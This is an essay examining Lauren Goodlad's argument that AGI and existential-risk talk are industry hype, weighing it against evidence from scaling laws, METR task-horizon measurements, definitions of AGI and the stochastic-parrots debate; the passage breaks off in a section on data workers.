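# Lauren Goodlad's critique of AGI and existential-risk talk as hype

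## Who Lauren Goodlad is and what she argues

Lauren M. E. Goodlad is a Distinguished Professor at Rutgers University and the editor of *Critical AI*, an academic journal about artificial intelligence and its place in society. She made her name as a scholar of Victorian literature. For some years she has also argued that technology companies oversell AI, that talk of machines soon equalling people helps them do it, and that harms already under way get too little attention. This puts her at odds with the companies and with researchers, including some with nothing to sell, who believe that advanced AI could end human life.

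The technology at issue is the large language model (LLM), a statistical model that developers train on very large amounts of text to predict what comes next. It processes text as tokens, which are fragments of words. During training, the model predicts the next token, then software compares the prediction with the actual token and slightly adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, to make a better prediction more likely next time. After many rounds, the model can generate text by assigning a probability to every possible next token, picking one, adding it to the text and repeating the process. Because the choice usually involves chance, the same question can produce different answers. Developers then train the model further to follow instructions, avoid harmful content and answer in ways people prefer, a stage that Dartmouth's glossary of AI terms calls fine-tuning. ChatGPT,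 which OpenAI released in November 2022, is a chatbot built on such a model. An "agent" is an LLM connected to other programs so that it can carry out tasks as well as talk.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a disputed term for AI that matches or exceeds people across most cognitive tasks. Existential risk, or x-risk, is the risk that something, here advanced AI, causes human extinction or permanently ruins humanity's prospects. People usually discuss the two together because most stories of how AI might end humanity begin with a system at least as capable as people are. Goodlad thinks AGI is largely a sales term, so she does not find those stories a good guide to policy.

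### From Victorian novels to chatbots

Goodlad's publications listed by Rutgers include *The Victorian Geopolitical Aesthetic*, a study of realism and sovereignty, and an article on what the novelist George Eliot can teach about statistical modelling. In 2018 she and several colleagues formed Critical AI @ Rutgers, an initiative that brings humanities scholars together with computer scientists, linguists and others. She told the student newspaper The Brown and White (2024) that she wanted a humanities journal on AI and a conversation with the people who build the technology. The National Endowment for the Humanities, the National Science Foundation and the Mellon Foundation have supported her work on AI. The Trump administration's cost-cutting office, DOGE, cancelled the Endowment's grant in April 2025, according to *Lauren Goodlad*, a short biography from the University of California Humanities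 Research Institute.

The journal followed in autumn 2023. Duke University Press's page for *Critical AI* lists two issues a year and many associate editors, among them the linguist Emily M. Bender, Goodlad's best-known ally, and the Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan. The page also includes rules for contributors that follow from Goodlad's views as editor. Contributors should name the particular technology they mean, may put "AI" in quotation marks, and may not submit work that an LLM has substantially written.

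Goodlad's main texts on AI span about five years. In *AI and the Human* (2021), an exchange of letters with Dimock in *PMLA*, the journal of the Modern Language Association, she was already complaining of hype, a year and a half before ChatGPT. *Now the Humanities Can Disrupt "AI"* (2023), written with Samuel Baker for the magazine *Public Books*, responded to the first wave of excitement about the chatbot. Later that year, according to the Rutgers English Department, she and Katherine Bode of the Australian National University edited and introduced "Data Worlds", the first issue of the journal *Critical AI*. "Beyond Chatbot-K" (April 2024), written with the Rutgers computer scientist Matthew Stone, introduced a two-part special issue on LLMs. *Toward a Critical Theory of Active Language*, an essay from late 2025, is part of a book in progress, *The Lifecycle of Writing Subjects*. In 2026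 the journal *Representations* published a longer essay for literary critics. An accompanying interview from University of California Press, *Putting Humanities in the Loop* (2026), is the fullest recent statement of her position in her own words.

### The label, the fiction and the air of inevitability

Goodlad told University of California Press that "AI" is "Big Tech's preferred rubric" for marketing very large statistical models, rather than the name of a specific technology. She said companies train these models on data from the internet, mostly without consent or payment. Three years earlier, she had put it more mildly in Rutgers School of Arts and Sciences' *Humanities professor leads interdisciplinary effort*, saying that what is called AI is usually "data-driven predictive analytics", meaning software that finds patterns in old records and uses them to predict new cases. The complaint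 has some practical force, because when one label covers a chatbot, a film recommendation and a program that reads X-rays, one product can benefit from the good reputation of another.

Science fiction adds to the confusion. Most people met "artificial intelligence" in films long before they met it at work, and Goodlad thinks they apply what they saw there to the real products. In *Critical AI Literacy*, a set of slides for librarians, Goodlad (2023) used the robot film *Metropolis* to illustrate what her audience should not be thinking about. Goodlad and Baker compared statistical models with a toddler. A small child needs only a few examples to tell a kangaroo from an elephant and knows that the kangaroo on a cup is not a real animal, while a statistical model needs thousands of examples of each object, from many angles and against many backgrounds, to achieve a modest version of the same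 skill. They concluded that machine "intelligence" bears little resemblance to human thought, and they blamed the persistent comparison between the two mainly on marketing, obscure technical talk and public ignorance.

Marketing is only partly to blame for that. Computer scientists were using words such as "learning" and "reasoning" decades before companies had chatbots to sell. According to the teaching guide that Goodlad helped to start, researchers adopted these human words early as shorthand for operations on numbers. Companies then used the words with the general public, who had no way of knowing they were shorthand. The toddler comparison shows that people and models learn differently, but it doesn't show how much a model can do once it has learned.

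Goodlad's argument about inevitability starts from an experience on 1 August 2025, when she opened Microsoft Word to begin an essay and found the company's chatbot, Copilot, on the blank page without having asked for it. In that essay she borrows two terms from the political theorist Langdon Winner. Technological somnambulism is sleepwalking through a great social change as if it were a software update, and technological determinism is treating the change as a force of nature. She argues that companies profit from both, and that they manufacture the impression of a natural force by spending so much that the product turns up everywhere. She cites the antitrust writer Matthew Stoller's estimate that between ten and twenty men are directing this spending. If that is even roughly right, particular people have decided to spread chatbots, and other people could decide otherwise.

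Belief in inevitability can have effects of its own. The hosts of the podcast *Citations Needed*, who interviewed Goodlad for *AI Hype and the Disciplining of "Creative," Academic, and Journalistic Labor*, argued that news stories about machines replacing writers give employers a standing threat, whether or not the machines can write. Their argument is consistent with Goodlad's.

Goodlad told University of California Press that she and Stone chose the subtitle "Beyond Chatbot-K" because companies mythologise version numbers to make progress look unstoppable. She thought the launch of GPT-5 was one of OpenAI's least impressive. She says the hype then moved to agents and to "reasoning" models, which use more computing power to compare possible answers. She added that she firmly stands behind almost every sentence in the 2024 special issue.

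This last remark commits her to a view about how fast AI is improving, as well as one about advertising. Companies do profit from the belief that AI is moving fast, so readers have good reason to check what they say, but the belief could still be true. If LLMs have improved quickly since 2024, some of what she hears as sales talk was accurate, and pointing to the companies' motives will not show which parts.

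### Why a Victorianist

Goodlad is a professor of Victorian literature. Her first answer to why someone in her field should study AI is "why not?" Her second is that historians of the nineteenth century have seen much of this before.

The most direct link is statistical. Francis Galton, a cousin of Charles Darwin, took up "anthropometrics", the measurement of human beings, and coined the word "eugenics". Goodlad told the Rutgers School of Arts and Sciences that linear regression originated in his work. Regression predicts one quantity from another by drawing the best line through past cases; Galton used it to relate children's heights to their parents'. A language model also predicts from past cases, but it has billions of adjustable numbers, while a straight line has two. Her history is a little compressed, since mathematicians were fitting curves to data by least squares well before Galton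 was born. He contributed the word "regression" and the application to human heredity. Regression also has good uses despite this early one, including in hospital statistics. The more serious part of the parallel is the wish to measure intelligence and rank people by it. Goodlad counts this among the pseudo-sciences of Galton's age and finds traces of it in the way people now talk about AI.

Goodlad also says generative AI has set off "a trillion dollar speculative bubble", and she reminds readers of Dickens and Trollope that bubbles are common in Victorian fiction. In Trollope's *The Way We Live Now*, for example, a financier of obscure origins sells shares in a railway that nobody seems eager to build. The comparison supports her critique less than she might like, because investors can overpay for a technology that still proves useful. British railway shares collapsed in the 1840s, but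 the railways stayed and changed the country.

The parallel with monopoly supports her argument better. In the list of Victorian precedents she gave University of California Press, she pairs several abuses with the responses they provoked. The exploitation of factory workers led to the slow growth of trade unions, booms and busts led to regulation and social welfare, and legislators curbed the few firms that had taken control of railroads, oil and steel. She also compares web scraping to the enclosure of common land, when landowners fenced off what villagers had shared, but names no remedy for it. The unions, regulation and curbs on monopoly are direct evidence against inevitability, because they show people changing arrangements that had looked settled.

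### The harms she names

The present harms Goodlad lists in *Toward a Critical Theory of Active Language* include the drain on energy, water and rare earths; the amplification of stereotypes and of dominant languages such as English; the taking of intellectual property; hidden and exploited labour; false and malicious content; and the ambition to turn creative and professional work into gig work. She also lists the deliberate use of the ELIZA effect, people's readiness to credit a talking program with understanding, named after a 1960s chatbot. For details, she refers readers to her introduction with Stone and to *Teaching Critical AI Literacies* (2023), a guide for teachers from Critical AI @ Rutgers.

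The guide represents a group's views, so it may not always reflect what Goodlad herself thinks. She and Sharon Stoerger drafted the first version in 2023, Bender advised on an early draft, and many people have since written and revised it. The group calls its subject "actually existing harms". Goodlad endorses the guide and repeats much of it under her own name, but any of the contributors may have written a given sentence.

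Its example on labour is the data workers who label, rate and correct the material that goes into AI models, often for low pay. Some of them, in the global South, read and label violent or disturbing content, which can traumatise them. Critical AI @ Rutgers put the number of low-paid workers behind chatbots in the millions. Goodlad herself adds in the 2026 interview that these workers make the models look smarter than they are. This connects the harm to the hype, because customers mistake what is partly the work of people they never see for machine intelligence.

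The guide relies for its environmental claims on reporting by *MIT Technology Review*, which drew partly on a report from Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory. Data centres used 4.4 per cent of American electricity in 2023, and by 2028 AI alone could use as much electricity each year as 22 per cent of the country's households. The first figure covers every kind of data centre, including those that store email and stream films. The second is an uncertain projection.

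The harm to education is the one closest to Goodlad's daily life. The guide cites Nataliya Kosmyna and colleagues, who in 2025 compared people who wrote essays with an LLM and people who wrote without one. The LLM users were worse at quoting from essays they had finished minutes before. This is a narrow test, and it cannot show what a year of such writing does to a student. Still, it bears on whether students think while they write, which is what a writing teacher worries about. The guide also says that universities are adopting chatbots before anyone has good evidence that they help. Goodlad made the same complaint in a talk at Duke in September 2026. The announcement, Franklin Humanities Institute's *Lauren Goodlad, "Teaching Critical AI Literacies"* (2026), objects to an industry-driven push for "AI first and fast", often with little or no consultation of the faculty who have to teach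 with the results.

### What she does not claim

Goodlad does not oppose machine learning. She told University of California Press that good can come from powerful pattern-finding in high-quality datasets that experts in a field have helped to curate for a specific task, such as those used in climate science, radiology and drug discovery. The teaching guide makes the same point, but it describes some specialised systems as harmful, including facial recognition and algorithmic pricing.

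She does not want to ban chatbots either. In February 2023, when schools were alarmed about ChatGPT, Goodlad and Baker wrote that the point was not for educators to "kill ChatGPT". In slides from that July, she predicted that teachers and students would find "lots of good reasons" to use some chatbots in particular ways, though not for college writing. By 2026 she had named a few areas where they might be appropriate, such as certain kinds of auditing, or computer science courses once students have the core skills. She says people who enjoy talking to chatbots should not be shamed or mocked for it. Her own students use the models as researchers, to "probe" what is inside them and how they behave. She told the Rutgers School of Arts and Sciences that being "critical" means asking of any supposed progress what kind it is, whom it serves and what effects it has, and that the word does not necessarily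 mean negative or even sceptical.

Goodlad therefore approves of narrow tools that experts have built for a known purpose, but is suspicious of general-purpose chatbots that companies sell for everything. This distinction was easy to draw in 2021, but it is harder now that people use general-purpose models for specialist work. Goodlad has noticed the difficulty in at least one case. She said in the 2026 interview that Anthropic's coding tool has accelerated the implications for how software developers will likely work and for the quality of their code.

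## Scaling laws and the claim that AGI is near

Goodlad makes her sharpest remark about AGI in note 7 of her essay on active language, where she criticizes industry enthusiasts who predict human-level AI from scaling laws. A scaling law is a fitted formula for how a model's prediction error falls as parameters (the model's adjustable numbers), data and computing power grow. She calls these laws "pseudo-scientific" and says that the enthusiasts who use them to predict AGI indulge in "a rhetoric of data positivism". Data positivism is her and Katherine Bode's term for the belief that more data brings more certain knowledge, regardless of what people lost or distorted in collecting it.

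Goodlad thinks that, with LLMs, people lose most of what makes words language. Someone once said or wrote each sentence in a training set to somebody else, in a particular place and for a reason. A company that scrapes the sentence keeps the words but not this context. Goodlad argues that talk of scale hides this difference between language and a collection of text. She sees the same habit spreading in universities, where some researchers now use LLMs to generate data they would once have collected.

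In note 21 of its teaching guide, Critical AI @ Rutgers also says that AGI is "poorly defined", that people often use the term for marketing, and that it is "bound up in the history of eugenics". Another note gives an example of faith in scale from Karen Hao's book *Empire of AI*. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, thought it "fairly likely" that data centres and power stations would soon cover the entire surface of the Earth, because AGI would be too useful not to exist.

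### What the Chinchilla formula predicts

The best-known scaling law comes from Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022). They trained more than 400 models of various sizes on various amounts of text and looked for a formula that fitted the results. They named the model they built to test their findings Chinchilla, and people now use the name for the formula too:

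L = 1.69 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28

N is the number of parameters, D is the number of tokens in the training text, and L is the loss, the model's average error when it predicts the next token. The 1.69 is the loss that would remain even with unlimited parameters and training text, because nobody can fully predict what a person will write next. The second term shrinks as the model grows, and the third shrinks as the training text grows.

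Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, which makes the second term about 0.08, the third about 0.16, and the loss about 1.94. Training a model with ten times the parameters on ten times the text would take roughly a hundred times as much computing, and the formula gives it a loss of about 1.81. Loss is a logarithm of probability, so a model at 1.94 typically gives the actual next token a probability of about one in seven, and a model at 1.81 gives it about one in six.

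Scaling laws correctly predicted the result of an expensive experiment, which pseudo-science seldom does. A DeepMind team's results implied that Gopher, an earlier DeepMind model with 280 billion parameters, was too big for the 300 billion tokens it had trained on. So the team used the same amount of computing to train Chinchilla, a model a quarter of the size, on more than four times as much text. As the team expected, Chinchilla had the lower loss. It also scored 67.5 per cent on a broad collection of exam questions, where Gopher had scored 60.

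Still, "law" is too strong a word. When Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues tried to replicate the Chinchilla fit in 2024, they got different constants, including 1.82 instead of 1.69 for the error that remains however large the model and its training text become. The original formula predicts an error of 1.81 for a model with ten times Chinchilla's parameters and training text, which is below the revised formula's minimum for any model. Goodlad is right to put "laws" in quotation marks, but "pseudo-scientific" is the wrong adjective for a measurement that other people can check and correct.

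Her objection to inferring AGI from these formulas is much stronger. Loss measures errors in predicting text, and no particular loss marks the point at which a model becomes as capable as a person. If that point were human skill at predicting text, models would have passed it long ago, since Buck Shlegeris and colleagues found in 2022 that people were worse at guessing the next token than even fairly small LLMs. Lower loss does tend to come with better performance on other tasks, as Chinchilla's exam results suggest. But predicting AGI from the formula requires knowing which abilities will arise at which loss, and the formula doesn't specify this. It also describes a model just after its first round of training, before data workers have rated or corrected its output.

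Data positivism is a fair name for forgetting what dataset size and loss don't measure. Dataset size, D, is a count of tokens, and a token from a conspiracy website counts as much as one from a textbook. If the test text contains a stereotype, a model that expects the stereotype will have a lower loss than one that doesn't.

### How long a task AI can complete

Many people who expect AGI soon rely on different evidence, namely the tasks that AI agents can complete. The most famous chart of these results comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. It uses a measure that Ziegler, Barnes and Chan (2025) proposed and called the time horizon. This is the length of task, measured by how long it takes humans, that an AI can complete with 50 per cent success.

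METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. METR hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, and times them on most of its tasks. The tasks are self-contained, and software can mark the answers. An AI agent attempts each task six times. The researchers fit an S-shaped curve relating the agent's chance of success to the time people needed, and find the task length at which that chance is 50 per cent.

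A two-hour horizon therefore refers to tasks that take a skilled person two hours. When the agent succeeds, it usually finishes several times faster. The 50 per cent success rate is an average over very uneven results. On tasks of around two hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and was inconsistent on the rest.

In early 2025 the best models had a horizon of about 50 minutes, and Ziegler and colleagues found that the figure had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In January 2026 the forecaster Ajeya Cotra, now at METR, guessed that the horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. Cotra (2026) reported in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that Claude Opus 4.6 was already at about 12 hours by early March, which made her forecast look much too cautious. In November Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) updated the measure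 with longer and more open-ended tasks in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and the horizon is doubling about every 3.6 months, according to figures from The Information cited by Faisal (2026) in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*. If that pace held, the horizon would reach a work year in about twenty months.

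The growth in time horizons is better established than any single horizon. In the previous version of its test, METR (2026) had timed humans on only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and relied on estimates for the rest. Most of the human times in the November version are estimates too. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler (2026) found that a systematic error in the human times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but that the doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version of the analysis.

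The time-horizon scale is uneven. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks that take humans 30 minutes are hardly any harder for AI than tasks that take 2 minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though each is a tenfold increase. Some of the early growth in time horizons may have required little improvement in AI ability.

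METR is careful not to say that a work-year horizon would be AGI. Its tasks are mostly about software and come with clear instructions, while most jobs involve other people and goals that no program can score. It expects horizons across all economically valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude. The models did badly on the few tests of judgment in the November update. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of the results useful. The models also scored philosophical arguments less well than people did. But they are improving on this kind of work too. Faisal reports that METR put Anthropic's Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, when a year earlier every model had been clearly below it.

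Naam (2026) goes further in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. He used data that OpenAI and Google had published on their own staff's use of AI to estimate the length of task their models complete 80 per cent of the time. Faisal gives his results as about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after an adjustment, and 9 at Google. Extrapolations from METR's chart for the same models were 33 and 41 times longer. The comparison is rough, because Naam reconstructed the METR figures from scores on other benchmarks. He also acknowledges the objection that some of the companies' tasks may have been impossible, but a thirtyfold gap is a lot for that to explain.

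None of this evidence depends on the idea that more data brings more certain knowledge, so Goodlad's footnote doesn't rebut it. A critic who wants to show that AGI is far off would do better to focus on the gap between how well AI does on tasks with checkable answers and on tasks that need judgment, and to track how fast that gap closes.

### The eugenics argument

On the link with eugenics, the teaching guide refers readers to Timnit Gebru, the computer scientist who founded the Distributed AI Research Institute, and the philosopher Émile P. Torres. In "The TESCREAL bundle" (2024), Gebru and Torres argue that the drive to build AGI has its roots in twentieth-century Anglo-American eugenics. TESCREAL is their acronym for seven overlapping movements: transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Their history begins with transhumanism,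 the project of improving the human species through technology. Julian Huxley popularised the word in 1957 and soon afterwards became president of the British Eugenics Society. Gebru and Torres trace the project through the later movements to the founders and funders of AGI companies, and say that eugenic attitudes about who counts as intelligent came with it. For instance, Ben Goertzel, who did much to popularise the term AGI, also wrote *A Cosmist Manifesto*.

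They also argue that engineers can test whether a system is safe for a defined purpose, but that nobody can properly test a system that is supposed to do everything. This is close to Goodlad's own reason for preferring narrow tools, and it would hold even if the TESCREAL genealogy were wrong.

*Foolhardy at best, and deceptive and dangerous at worst* is an excerpt from *The AI Con*, a 2025 book by Bender and Alex Hanna, who is director of research at Gebru's institute. Bender and Hanna build their case on one paper, *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence*, which Sébastien Bubeck and colleagues at Microsoft published in 2023. The paper presented GPT-4 as showing the first signs of AGI. An earlier version took its definition of intelligence from a 1994 letter to the *Wall Street Journal*, which Linda Gottfredson wrote and 52 psychologists signed. The letter defended *The Bell Curve*, a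 book that claims racial groups differ in intelligence, mostly for genetic reasons. After Bender and Hanna told Bubeck what else the letter said, his team quickly removed the citation and the definition. Bender and Hanna conclude that no one can measure general intelligence, and that discussions of intelligence, in people or machines, are "race science all the way down".

The team's removal of its definition of intelligence supports the complaint that AGI is poorly defined better than it supports the complaint about eugenics. The definition described a general capacity to reason, plan, solve problems and learn from experience, and a reader can accept it while rejecting everything Gottfredson wrote about genes. GPT-4's answers to the test questions didn't depend on it. But it is embarrassing that a team could announce the first sparks of AGI and then take out its definition.

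A bad origin does not by itself discredit a concept, as the later use of Galton's regression shows. The origin matters when people still rely on one of the original assumptions without noticing. Here the assumption would be that intelligence is a single quantity by which one can rank people, and now machines. Some talk of "superintelligence" does seem to assume this, though METR's measure does not, since it records only whether an agent finished a task. The ambition to build human-level machines also has a more ordinary source in the 1955 research proposal by John McCarthy and others. And the TESCREAL bundle includes people who want to stop AGI as well as people racing to build it, so one can infer little from their shared ancestry about what any of them wants now. In her own essay, Goodlad writes of a "eugenics-inflected" discourse of "AI", which is a weaker claim than her allies make and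 easier to defend.

### Attempts to define AGI

In October 2025 Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, and a large group of co-authors tried to settle what AGI means. *A Definition of AGI* describes it as AI that matches or exceeds the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. The co-authors include Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning who warns that AI could cause human extinction, and Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of hype about LLMs. The paper uses ten broad abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a standard psychological account of how human mental abilities fit together, and gives each ability ten points out of a hundred. GPT-4 (2023) scored 27 per cent and GPT-5 (2025) scored 57 per cent. Both scored zero for storing new long-term memories.

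Unlike most uses of the term, this definition sets a test that a model can fail. The scores also distinguish a chatbot that knows a great deal from one that can learn a job over several months. But a score of 57 per cent does not mean that a model is 57 per cent of the way to AGI, because the missing abilities may be the hardest to add, and someone else could choose not to weight the abilities equally.

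The scheme is also open to Bender and Hanna's objection, because Raymond Cattell and John Carroll, two of the three psychologists in the theory's name, signed Gottfredson's letter. If a definition's origins were enough to discredit it, this one would be discredited. But Hendrycks and colleagues don't rank people, and they publish ten separate scores, which makes it hard to mistake a model's abilities for a single thing that it has more or less of. Their scheme's weakness is that it also gives a single total, which encourages that mistake.

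A few months earlier, Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025) had argued in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* that researchers should give up AGI as a goal. The 16 co-authors, some of them at Google and the AI company Hugging Face, deliberately don't define AGI. They think people disagree about AGI because they disagree about which abilities are worth having and for whom, so a technical definition only conceals a political choice. Their example is OpenAI's phrase about outperforming humans at "most economically valuable work", which makes economic value the standard for a whole field of research. They also worry that if nobody has said exactly what "general" means, almost any good result can pass for progress towards it, and developers can put off deciding what a system is for.

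They would probably not welcome Hendrycks's scorecard. They complain that when researchers turn AGI into a benchmark, laboratories compete for the top score whether or not it reflects anything useful. They doubt that even ARC, a well-known set of reasoning puzzles, does more good than harm. They want to replace AGI with many specific goals, chosen with help from people in more disciplines and communities. If the field must have a single goal, they suggest "supporting and benefiting human beings", which is at least as vague as AGI.

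The advice from Blili-Hamelin and colleagues is sensible for someone choosing a research project, but less useful to someone trying to predict how AI will develop. Even if every laboratory stopped using the word AGI, it would still matter a great deal whether an AI agent can do a year of a programmer's work by the summer of 2028.

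## What language models can do: the stochastic-parrots argument and the record since

Goodlad's doubts about AGI rest on her view that LLMs process words without understanding them. She takes much of this view from a paper that Emily Bender and Timnit Gebru published with two colleagues in March 2021, twenty months before ChatGPT was released.

### Form and meaning

In *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021), Bender, Gebru and colleagues asked whether language models such as GPT-3 and Google's smaller BERT had grown too big. The paper mostly collects earlier criticism, and fewer people might have read it if Google had not objected. Weil (2023) reports in *You Are Not a Parrot*, a magazine profile of Bender, that Google approved the paper and then told its staff to take their names off it. Gebru, who led Google's Ethical AI team with Margaret Mitchell, refused and lost her job in December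 2020. Mitchell changed her name on the paper to "Shmargaret Shmitchell" and lost her job in February 2021. Both women say Google was retaliating against them.

The argument about meaning starts from a common idea in linguistics, that a language is a system of signs, each pairing a form, such as a string of letters, with a meaning. An LLM's training text contains only the forms. A reader can connect the word "coconut" with a thing, but a model has only the words that tend to occur near it. Bender and colleagues conclude that a model has no access to meaning and succeeds only at tasks that can be solved by manipulating form. They therefore compare it to a "stochastic" (random) parrot, which strings words together by probability "without any reference to meaning".

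They also contrast language models with people in conversation, who share some background, know that they share it, and keep track of what the other person is likely to think. Nothing in a model's training resembles this, so in their view its text reflects no intention to communicate and no model of the world or of the reader. They attribute any apparent coherence to readers, who can't help imagining an author and filling in what the author must have meant.

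Good experimental evidence supported this in 2021. Timothy Niven and Hung-Yu Kao had studied BERT's performance on a test of choosing the unstated assumption that makes an argument work. BERT scored 77 per cent, close to what untrained people scored. Niven and Kao found that it was relying on words such as "not", which were unevenly spread between right and wrong answers. When they evened out the spread, BERT did little better than guessing.

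Bender and Alexander Koller had made the case more vividly in 2020 with a thought experiment. As Weil retells it, two English speakers on separate desert islands exchange messages by telegraph. A clever octopus taps the cable, learns the statistical patterns in their messages and begins to answer in place of one of them. This works until the other speaker writes that a bear is attacking her and asks what she can do with some sticks. The octopus doesn't know what bears or sticks are, so it can't give her useful advice.

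The octopus story makes both a claim about understanding and a prediction about performance. The prediction has not held up, since current chatbots give sensible advice about bears. Bender can reply that the internet is full of such advice, whereas the octopus had heard only two people chatting. But if the octopus fails because it has too little text, the story doesn't show that text alone can't be enough.

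There is also evidence against the claim that LLMs have no model of the world. Kenneth Li and colleagues (2022) trained a small language model only on lists of moves from the board game Othello, without giving it the rules or a picture of the board. They could read the position of the pieces from the model's internal activity, and when they altered that activity to represent a different position, the model's predicted moves changed to match. Othello is an easy case because the moves completely determine the position, whereas sentences do not determine the state of the world. Still, a system trained only on form can evidently build a representation of what the form is about.

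Some linguists reject the view of meaning that Bender starts from. Christopher Manning of Stanford told Weil that it is too narrow, and he has proposed that a word's meaning is simply a description of the contexts in which it appears. By that definition, a model that has processed billions of contexts has learned a good deal about meaning. Manning is a partner in a venture fund that invests in AI, while Bender has no financial stake, but his position doesn't depend on his investments. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, tweeted a cruder objection days after ChatGPT came out: "i am a stochastic parrot, and so r u". Bender thinks people who say this are devaluing themselves to match what the model can do.

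### Bias, undocumented data and energy

The paper's practical warnings do not depend on a theory of meaning. One is that a bigger dataset is not necessarily more representative. OpenAI collected GPT-2's training text by following links from Reddit, where 67 per cent of American users in 2016 were men and 64 per cent were between 18 and 29. Filtering can make a dataset even less representative. The makers of one large dataset discarded every page containing any of about 400 "bad" words, most of them about sex. Bender and colleagues pointed out that this would also remove pages where gay and transgender people write about themselves.

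They use "documentation debt" to describe a dataset whose contents nobody has recorded and which has grown too big to document afterwards. Without a record, it is hard to trace a harm to its cause or hold anyone responsible for it. They recommended collecting only as much text as the budget allows someone to document. The industry did the opposite, and in *Don't Try to Get Answers from a Stochastic Parrot*, Bender (2024) still described training collections as trillions of words, mostly undocumented.

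On energy, the paper relied on an estimate by Emma Strubell and colleagues that one elaborate training procedure had emitted 284 tonnes of carbon dioxide, compared with about 5 tonnes a year for an average person. That estimate was far too high. David Patterson and colleagues at Google later put the true figure at about 3 tonnes. Other parts of the argument have held up better. Bender and colleagues pointed out that running a model for its users might eventually cost more than training it. They also asked whether it was fair for people in the Maldives and Sudan to suffer climate damage from English-language models when nobody was building comparable ones for Dhivehi or Sudanese Arabic.

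### Goodlad's route through literary theory

Goodlad told University of California Press that her theory of language use borrows from this paper's authors, as well as from writing studies, sociolinguistics and psycholinguistics. The teaching guide that Bender advised on calls LLMs "stochastic parrots". Goodlad's own argument reaches the same conclusion, but in more steps.

It begins with J. L. Austin, the philosopher who pointed out that people do things by speaking, such as promising or apologising. The psycholinguist Herbert Clark built on Austin in *Using Language* (1996). Goodlad takes from Clark the idea that language, whether speech, gesture or writing, involves actions people take when they want others to recognise what they mean. She describes this wish with a phrase borrowed from Jacques Derrida, *vouloir-dire*, which she translates as "the desire to say". The phrase is ordinary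 French for "to mean", and literally "wanting to say".

She then turns to Ferdinand de Saussure, the founder of structural linguistics. In his terms, a sign combines a signifier (the sound or written mark) with a signified (the concept). Goodlad argues that LLMs train on the signifiers without the signs. A model also has no intent to communicate, so it can mimic language but doesn't understand it as a human reader does. In her slides for librarians, Goodlad called this "probabilistic mimicry".

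Saussure also separated *langue*, the system of a language, from *parole*, what people say and write, and he studied *langue*. Goodlad thinks literary critics inherited his preference and so may mistake an LLM for a working version of *langue*. She finds it closer to the "distributional hypothesis" of the linguist Zellig Harris, who studied words through the contexts they occur in. Manning's view of meaning comes from the same tradition. He and Goodlad seem to agree fairly well about what an LLM picks up from text, but to disagree about whether that amounts to meaning.

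Goodlad differs from Bender largely because she has a different audience. Bender mostly argues with computer scientists who take high test scores for understanding. Goodlad's readers are literary critics, many of whom learned in graduate school to be uneasy about the obvious fact that people write because they have something to say. She wants them to admit that they have always believed it, since otherwise they would not work so hard on their students' writing.

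Derrida is an awkward ally here. In the 1971 lecture that Goodlad quotes, he argued that writing must remain readable when its author is absent or dead, and that no intention fully controls what it means. *Does Writing have a Future?*, an essay on LLMs and deconstruction, discusses the parrots critique under the heading of "logocentrism", Derrida's name for the habit of treating writing as secondary to a living voice or mind. Goodlad can reasonably answer that Derrida doubted whether people's intentions govern their words but did not deny that people have intentions. Still, his argument suggests that a text can mean something to a reader even if nobody meant it. On those terms, a chatbot's summary of a contract can be accurate and useful.

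The premise about signifiers has become less accurate since 2021. Critical AI @ Rutgers acknowledges in a note that training data now includes images as well as words, and developers also train agents by having them run programs and observe the results. Bender and Koller allowed that a model might learn meaning if its text came with some connection to the world. These changes don't give a model a desire to say anything, so they weaken Goodlad's argument less than Bender and Koller's.

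### The ELIZA effect

If LLMs don't understand, Goodlad needs to explain why so many people feel that they do. Part of her answer is the ELIZA effect, named after a program Joseph Weizenbaum wrote at MIT in the 1960s. ELIZA imitated a psychotherapist, largely by turning the user's statements back into questions, and Weizenbaum was disturbed by how readily people confided in it.

In a 2024 history of chatbots written with Matthew Stone and Natalie Sammons, Goodlad argues that OpenAI abandoned decades of good practice when it built a chatbot that refers to itself in the first person. Critical AI @ Rutgers adds that companies now make money from the effect of this design, citing Meta's plan to use people's conversations with its chatbot to personalise advertisements. According to Bender, the model predicts likely words, its designers steer it towards answers that human raters will score highly,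 and the chat window presents the result as a conversation. She says users are so practised at making sense of language that they imagine a mind behind it.

This is a good reason to distrust the impression of understanding that a chat gives. But the effect is on people's perceptions, so it can't explain why a program written by an LLM runs correctly.

### Data workers and automatic checking

Goodlad instead gives data workers much of the credit for how competent LLMs seem. She told University of California Press that the models need so much of this help because they don't understand language. Some of the workers in Kenya who labelled abusive material for OpenAI earned $2 an hour, according to Weil.

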